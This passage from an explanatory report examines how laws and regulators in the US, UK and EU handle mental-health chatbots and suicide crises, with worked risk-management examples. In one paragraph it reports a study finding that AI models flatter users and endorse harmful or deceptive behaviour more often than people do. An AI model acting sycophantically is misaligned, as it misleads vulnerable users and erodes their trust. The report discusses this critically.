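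Most of the harm Daum describes comes from surprise, so a rule that also required advance notice and an introduction, as at Larkfield, could reduce that harm. Some users would still dislike the takeover, and others would welcome a human.

The objection also applies to the rule China kept. A phone call from a relative who has just learned of Ruth's suicidal thoughts is at least as sudden as a message from a counsellor, and she may find it harder to face someone she knows. Regulators may have dropped the takeover to protect users' privacy, but contacting a relative reveals more than a takeover would.

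### The case for a legal duty

Supporters of regulation argue that chatbot companies know some of their users may be suicidal, and so should be required to prepare for it, as swimming pool operators prepare for swimmers who get into difficulty. Families have sued chatbot companies over suicides, and OpenAI has estimated how many of its users may be suicidal.

The market also gives companies little reason to prepare well for crises. A user in crisis can't compare several apps' emergency procedures, and a feature that ends a conversation or sends the user elsewhere reduces use. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection cites research published in *Science* in March 2026 on sycophancy, AI models' tendency to flatter and agree with users. The models endorsed deceptive, harmful or illegal behaviour 49% more often than people did, and users trusted sycophantic models more and were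 keener to use them again. The researchers concluded that the feature that causes harm also drives engagement.

Companies do face some market pressure. OpenAI introduced Trusted Contact although none of the US laws in the table requires third-party alerts, perhaps to avoid lawsuits and bad publicity. But a company with a smaller companion app that few journalists write about may not face the same pressure.

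The last step in the argument is that a specific duty is much easier for outsiders to check than a general duty to "keep users safe" would be. For example, an inspector can type a suicidal message into a chatbot and see whether a crisis number appears.

Legislators have mostly required what is easiest to check, a displayed phone number, which does little to ensure that anyone answers. They could also check stronger duties, since a log of when a user asked for a person and when one replied is no harder to inspect than a screenshot of a hotline notice.

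### Could liability make chatbots less helpful?

Jess Miers, a law professor, and Ray Yeh, a law student, think the present approach could leave users worse off. They point to the familiar reasons people confide in chatbots, and add that some people feel their thoughts are too fleeting for a crisis line. They cite a study of more than 1,000 Replika users, 30 of whom said it had helped them avoid suicide.

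Miers and Yeh argue that the new laws assume companies must prevent suicide. No company can always do so, and after a death it may face a claim over any conversation that somebody later links to it. They argue that a cautious company will therefore show 988 to everyone who sounds unhappy, or end the conversation. Either response may slightly reduce the company's legal risk, but it can also frustrate or shame users and stop them from saying more. Miers and Yeh add that liability discourages companies from improving their detection of suicide risk. They cite social-media platforms, which they say responded to regulatory pressure by restricting or banning discussion of suicide, driving people to places with less support.

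SB 243 does create this incentive. With the invented detector from earlier, moving from the middle threshold to the looser one catches 20 more crises a day and adds almost 3,000 false alerts. Each missed crisis could cost the company $1,000 or more if a court found that a violation of the law had injured the user, while a needless referral costs it nothing. A company that considered only these costs would choose the looser threshold and send thousands of people who were just having a bad day to a suicide hotline.

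Miers and Yeh make a weaker case that the laws require cold replies. They say SB 243 halts mental-health conversations unless the company has a protocol. But a chatbot can comply by showing the number and then continuing to listen, which is close to the reply that participants in the Varadarajan survey liked best. The long replies in DistressBench, which came out after both the Californian and New York laws took effect, also suggest that companies have not switched to bare templates so far. Finished apps may differ from the models in that test, though, and companies could become more cautious if they start to lose in court.

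The benefits they cite are also uncertain. The 30 Replika users described their own experience, and nobody can know what would have happened to them without Replika. Their reports are a good reason not to shut such services down, but they can't show that a duty to refer would make the services worse.

Miers and Yeh would prefer public funding for better detection of suicide risk, and perhaps a liability shield similar to Section 230, the US law that protects websites from most claims over what their users post. They warn against imposing clinical rules on general-purpose chatbots, because mandatory reporting already deters people from seeking help. A broad shield would let companies experiment without fear of lawsuits, but it would also leave a grieving family no way to hold a company accountable for doing nothing.

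Utah's affirmative defence is a more promising compromise, since a company has to do something to earn it. Kaveladze and colleagues suggest a similar protection for developers who follow agreed guidelines. The value of such protection depends on what the state requires in return. If a hotline notice is enough, a company can earn it with little effort by giving Ruth another phone number.

Miers and Yeh are open to human involvement and mention research suggesting that the most promising approach may be for AI to flag risk in real time and for trained people to step in. A legislature could offer legal protection to companies that both do this and publish how many users asked for a person, how many reached one and how long they waited.

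## What do medical-device and AI safety rules require?

The maker of a medical device must look for ways its product could hurt people and show that it has dealt with them. Few chatbot makers have this duty, because it depends on what the company offers the product for. Those that do must find out what happens when a user asks for a person and nobody answers.

### One app, two advertisements

Evenlight is an invented app with a chatbot, breathing exercises and a mood diary. One advertisement reads "Unwind after a long day and build healthy habits," and another, for the same software, reads "Treats depression in adults."

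In US law, a medical device includes any product intended to diagnose, treat or prevent a disease. Software for encouraging a healthy lifestyle is not a device if it is unrelated to disease. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can infer a product's intended use from the company's statements and the product's design and distribution, according to FDA's *Digital Health Advisory Committee (DHAC) Executive Summary* (2025). The second advertisement would make Evenlight a device, while the first probably would not. But if the "healthy habits" version scored users for depression and gave them a course of therapy, the FDA could conclude that the company intended it as treatment, however carefully the advertisement was worded.

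Some software counts as a medical device but poses so little risk that the FDA chooses not to enforce its device rules. One example is an app that offers psychiatric patients a "skill of the day" to use when they feel anxious.

A general-purpose chatbot doesn't become a medical device just because Ruth uses it as her therapist every evening. The device rules would apply to Larkfield, which has a clinician on call, because the clinic offers it as care, but they probably wouldn't apply to the chatbot, which has nobody on call.

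At an FDA hearing in November 2025, Diana Zuckerman, president of the health research group NCHR, argued that the distinction is flawed because vulnerable users can move quickly from mild problems to a crisis. Thomas Hull of Slingshot AI, which makes the wellness chatbot Ash, said existing rules address the main risks of such products, a view that would benefit his company. Zuckerman's objection is convincing about crises, since the danger depends on what Ruth writes and not on the advertisement she saw. Legislators could require any app that invites people to confide in it to test its crisis procedure, without requiring a clinical trial for every wellness app.

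The FDA updated its guidance on wellness products in January 2026. The law firm Foley & Lardner says the update covers AI chatbots, among other technologies. Innolitics, a consultancy that helps companies through FDA review, thinks the agency mostly tightened definitions and added examples (*2026 Clinical Decision Support and General Wellness Guidance Updates*, 2026).

### What the FDA's advisers said

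The hearing was part of a meeting of the FDA's Digital Health Advisory Committee, whose advice is not binding. By then the FDA had authorised more than 1,200 devices that use AI, none of them for mental health. The chair excluded general-purpose chatbots from the discussion.

The FDA asked the committee to imagine a chatbot that a clinician prescribes to an adult with major depression who has refused therapy, for use alone at home. The agency then asked about selling it without a prescription and about letting it diagnose people by itself. *FDA questions on genAI-enabled chatbots raise concerns from expert panel* (Craven, 2025) reports that members at times seemed not to know what to say.

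The committee thought current AI could not reliably do what diagnosis without a clinician requires, including detecting suicidality. FDA's *Digital Health Advisory Committee (DHAC) Meeting Brief Summary* (2025) records that a product that diagnoses without a clinician would need a way to stop, or to escalate care, when it was uncertain or the risk was high. Even for the prescription version, members wanted trials to report how often the device missed a safety problem and to exclude fewer people. The two requests are related because a trial that excludes suicidal patients, as the Woebot and Therabot trials largely did, will include few crises that the software could miss.

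**Escalation.** According to the FDA's *24 Hour Summary of the Digital Health Advisory Committee* (2025), patients should agree a plan with their clinician before they start, in case their symptoms get worse, and developers could consider a "single tap" button for reaching more support, such as emergency services. The summary doesn't specify who should answer or how soon. The plan might help Ruth more than the button, since it can name someone who has agreed to take her call at night.

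**Human oversight.** Members wanted testing to begin under a clinician's supervision and proceed in steps. They also discussed requiring trials to show that an autonomous device performs as well as one with human involvement, a comparison the Therabot trial did not make.

One committee member, Dr Liran, asked how to stop companies from satisfying a "human in the loop" rule with too few people. Chase Chick, whose company Gray Sky AI has a licensed counsellor step in when a conversation raises concerns, answered that the rules must require enough licensed professionals for the number of users, but the minutes don't include a figure. A maximum waiting time would probably work better than a staffing ratio, which doesn't account for busy nights.

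Because developers keep updating the models, the committee wanted companies to watch for declining performance, overuse and harm to patients after release, and to let the prescriber see how the patient uses the device. Speakers disagreed about who should do the checking. Jacobson, of the Therabot team, wanted developers to test their own products continually while the FDA audits the process. Michael Abrams of the advocacy group Public Citizen wanted the FDA to examine the risk that a device's behaviour will change before authorising it. Zuckerman doubted that an understaffed agency could keep up.

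For patients aged 21 and under, the committee wanted continuous clinician oversight and strongly disliked the idea of selling such a device without a prescription.

### What the FDA has done since

In August 2026, the FDA published a discussion paper on generative AI in medical devices and invited comments until 19 October. FDA's *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* states that the paper is not guidance and changes no policy. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) says formal policy could be months or years away. The law firm also notes that the paper does not settle which functions count as devices, so Evenlight's maker would still have to determine which of its functions do.

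Under the approach in its discussion paper, the FDA would rate each function by how independently it acts and how much harm a wrong output could do (Innolitics, *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper*, 2026). Adding "talk to your doctor" to firm advice would not lower the function's rating. The FDA would also judge whole conversations, because a chat that begins with general information can drift into telling the user what to do.

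One of ten proposed tests covers recognising danger and escalating. It would measure how long the device takes to escalate as a conversation develops and whether it reassures people too readily. It would penalise both too much and too little escalation. The test resembles the four-step scale that Areias and colleagues used, but also measures time to escalation. Because it tests only the software, in bulk and without patients, a chatbot could pass by recommending a counsellor at the right moment even if no counsellor was on duty.

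The FDA also asks whether it should accept more uncertainty before a product goes on sale in return for closer monitoring afterwards. Innolitics, a consultancy whose clients would save money under this approach, strongly favours it, arguing that a study tests one fixed version while monitoring can catch failures nobody predicted. In a crisis, however, monitoring may find a fault only after it has hurt someone. A company can test its handoffs and night staffing before launch, so there is little reason to postpone those tests. Relying on later monitoring makes more sense for rare model errors, which are harder to find in advance.

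MedTech Dive reports that no medical device on the market uses generative AI in a regulated way. But Innolitics says that in December 2025 the FDA cleared UpDoc, which has a narrow language-model function that clinicians supervise. The two sources may define regulated use differently, and neither reports an authorised therapy chatbot. According to MedTech Dive, a pilot programme called TEMPO exempts participants from authorisation before sale, and one participant is Limbic's AI voice agent, which delivers cognitive behavioural therapy. Patients may therefore use such a product before the FDA has reviewed it in the usual way.

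### The UK's two tests

In Britain, the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) published guidance on digital mental-health technology in February 2025. It tests whether the product has a medical purpose and whether the software does enough to count as a device. An app that only displayed fixed pages about depression would probably fail the second test. Evenlight writes a different reply for each user, so with the "treats depression" claim, it would probably count as a device.

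Regulating a tool as a medical device may not lead to much outside scrutiny in Great Britain. The device rules there still derive from older EU law, which puts much software in Class I, the lowest-risk class, and makers of Class I devices generally declare their own compliance. The MHRA plans to move more software into higher classes, and in September 2025 it launched a national commission to advise on rules for AI in health care.

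Since June 2025, stricter rules have required manufacturers to monitor their devices actively after sale and report serious incidents within 15 days at most. A separate NHS standard in England, DCB0129, requires makers of health software to keep a hazard log and a written safety case. It can apply even if the software is not a medical device, so an NHS buyer might scrutinise a wellness chatbot more closely than the MHRA would.

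### When is a chatbot high-risk in the EU?

The EU's AI Act reserves its strictest duties for high-risk systems, and a mental-health tool can become one in two main ways.

An AI mental-health tool may be a medical device that an outside body must check before sale. EU device law puts software in Class IIa or higher if it provides information for decisions about diagnosis or treatment, and software in those classes needs the outside check. If sold as a depression treatment, Evenlight would probably be high-risk because it would need this check, although its maker might argue for Class I. If sold with the "healthy habits" claim instead, it would not be a medical device.

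Alternatively, the tool may do one of the jobs listed in the Act's Annex III, which include sorting emergency calls, triaging emergency patients, and recognising emotions from biometric data such as a voice or face. An app that judged Ruth's mood from her voice could meet the Act's definition of emotion recognition, but one that uses only her typed words doesn't.

| Tool | High-risk? | High-risk duties apply from |
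|---|---|---|
| Therapy chatbot that is a device in Class IIa or above | Yes | 2 August 2028 |
| Software that ranks emergency calls or patients | Yes | 2 December 2027 |
| App that infers emotion from the user's voice | Usually | 2 December 2027 |
| Wellness, companion or general-purpose chatbot, text only | Usually not | Never, unless its purpose changes |

The EU postponed the Act's original dates in an amending law, which entered into force in July 2026, according to the National Law Review. The high-risk duties will now apply to most clinical chatbots from 2 August 2028. That could change, because the European Commission proposed in December 2025 to move medical devices to a different part of the Act, so that the high-risk duties would apply to them only through device law.

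### Understanding, doubting and overruling the software

Article 14 of the Act requires a high-risk system's maker to design it so that people can oversee it effectively. Besides being able to stop it, the people assigned to this job must be able to:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and notice when it behaves unexpectedly
- remain aware that they may rely on it too much
- interpret its output correctly
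- decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse its output.

If Larkfield operated in the EU, a clinician would need to know more about its risk detector than that it was "95% accurate". She would need to know which crises it misses, such as those that users present as fiction. A warning about over-reliance in the training slides might satisfy an inspector, but hiding the software's rating from her at first would do more to prevent over-reliance. She would also need to be able to change Ruth's rating from "low risk" to "urgent" and have that change move Ruth up the queue. Reversing a chatbot's reply is harder, since Ruth may already have read it.

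The maker must build these measures in or tell the clinic how to carry them out. Under Article 26, the clinic must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and support them. Neither article sets a number of staff or a response time, or requires that the user be able to reach the overseers. A clinician could do the job from a dashboard without ever writing to Ruth. But oversight must be proportionate to the system's risk and autonomy, which gives a regulator some grounds to ask who is monitoring the system at 1:40.

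### Why the GDPR seldom gives Ruth a live person

Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data-protection law, protects people from decisions that are made solely by automated means and have a legal or similarly significant effect on them. Where it allows such decisions on the basis of contract or consent, people can demand "human intervention". A chatbot's reply to Ruth usually isn't such a decision, even if it upsets her.

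Some decisions made around the chat could qualify, such as software refusing Ruth a place in a treatment programme or giving her such a low priority that she effectively gets no care. In the SCHUFA case of 2023, the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on it. By analogy, a suicide-risk score might count if clinicians nearly always follow it, even though they formally make the decision. No court seems to have ruled on that.

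Even then, Article 22 entitles Ruth to have a person reconsider the decision, not to see a counsellor. This could help her challenge a refusal of treatment, but the company normally has up to a month to act on her request, so she can't rely on it for an answer tonight.

### When somebody asks for a person and nobody answers

Risk management turns general duties such as "effective oversight" into something an inspector can check. Device makers generally follow the international standard ISO 14971. FDA staff recommended it to the committee for AI therapy and named missed crises as one hazard. Under the standard, a maker identifies what could go wrong, estimates how likely and how severe the harm would be, adds controls, tests them, and judges whether the remaining risk, called residual risk, is acceptable.

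The standard ranks controls, with removing the danger through design first, protective measures second, and warnings last. A notice that "this app is not a crisis service" is therefore the weakest kind of control.

Suppose Larkfield's patients ask for a person at night 400 times a year. Before testing, the clinic decides that no more than one request in 1,000 may go unanswered. (All the numbers here are invented.) Its file might contain these entries:

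| What goes wrong | Control | Test | Residual risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| The clinician on call sleeps through the alert | A backup clinician | 100 unannounced night drills for each | Each misses 10% |
| Both clinicians miss it | Automatic call to the crisis centre | Test calls at the busiest hours | The centre fails to answer 5% |
| The alert server fails | Automatic call from a separate system | Staff switch the server off without warning | The server is down 1% of the time |
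| Everything fails | An honest message, with 988 and 911 on the screen | Patients show that they can find and use the numbers | Some will not call |

If the three people or services fail independently, the chance that nobody answers is 10% × 10% × 5%, or one in 2,000, which is well within the limit. But this calculation leaves out the server. If the alerts and the call to the crisis centre both depend on it, no request reaches anyone while it is down, and about one request in 95 goes unanswered, or four a year instead of one every five years.

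Moving the crisis-centre call to a separate system brings the figure back to just under one in 1,000, so Larkfield barely meets its limit. Adding a third clinician would hardly help during a server failure, because the alert to that clinician would not arrive either.

The estimate is still uncertain. Ten missed alerts in 100 drills are consistent with a true rate of about 5% to 18%, and a flu outbreak could make both clinicians more likely to miss alerts at the same time. Larkfield could test the whole chain instead, but it would need about 3,000 drills without a failure to be 95% confident of meeting its limit. Testing each part and then counting failures in actual use is more practical.

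The clinic must also check whether its controls create new risks. For instance, the call to the crisis centre reveals Ruth's distress to another organisation, so Larkfield's opening notice has to mention the call.

After launch, the clinic should investigate every unanswered request. If one request in 1,000 goes unanswered, it would expect one about every two and a half years. At that rate, two would occur in the first year only about 6% of the time, so if that happens, Larkfield should assume its estimate was wrong and reopen the file.
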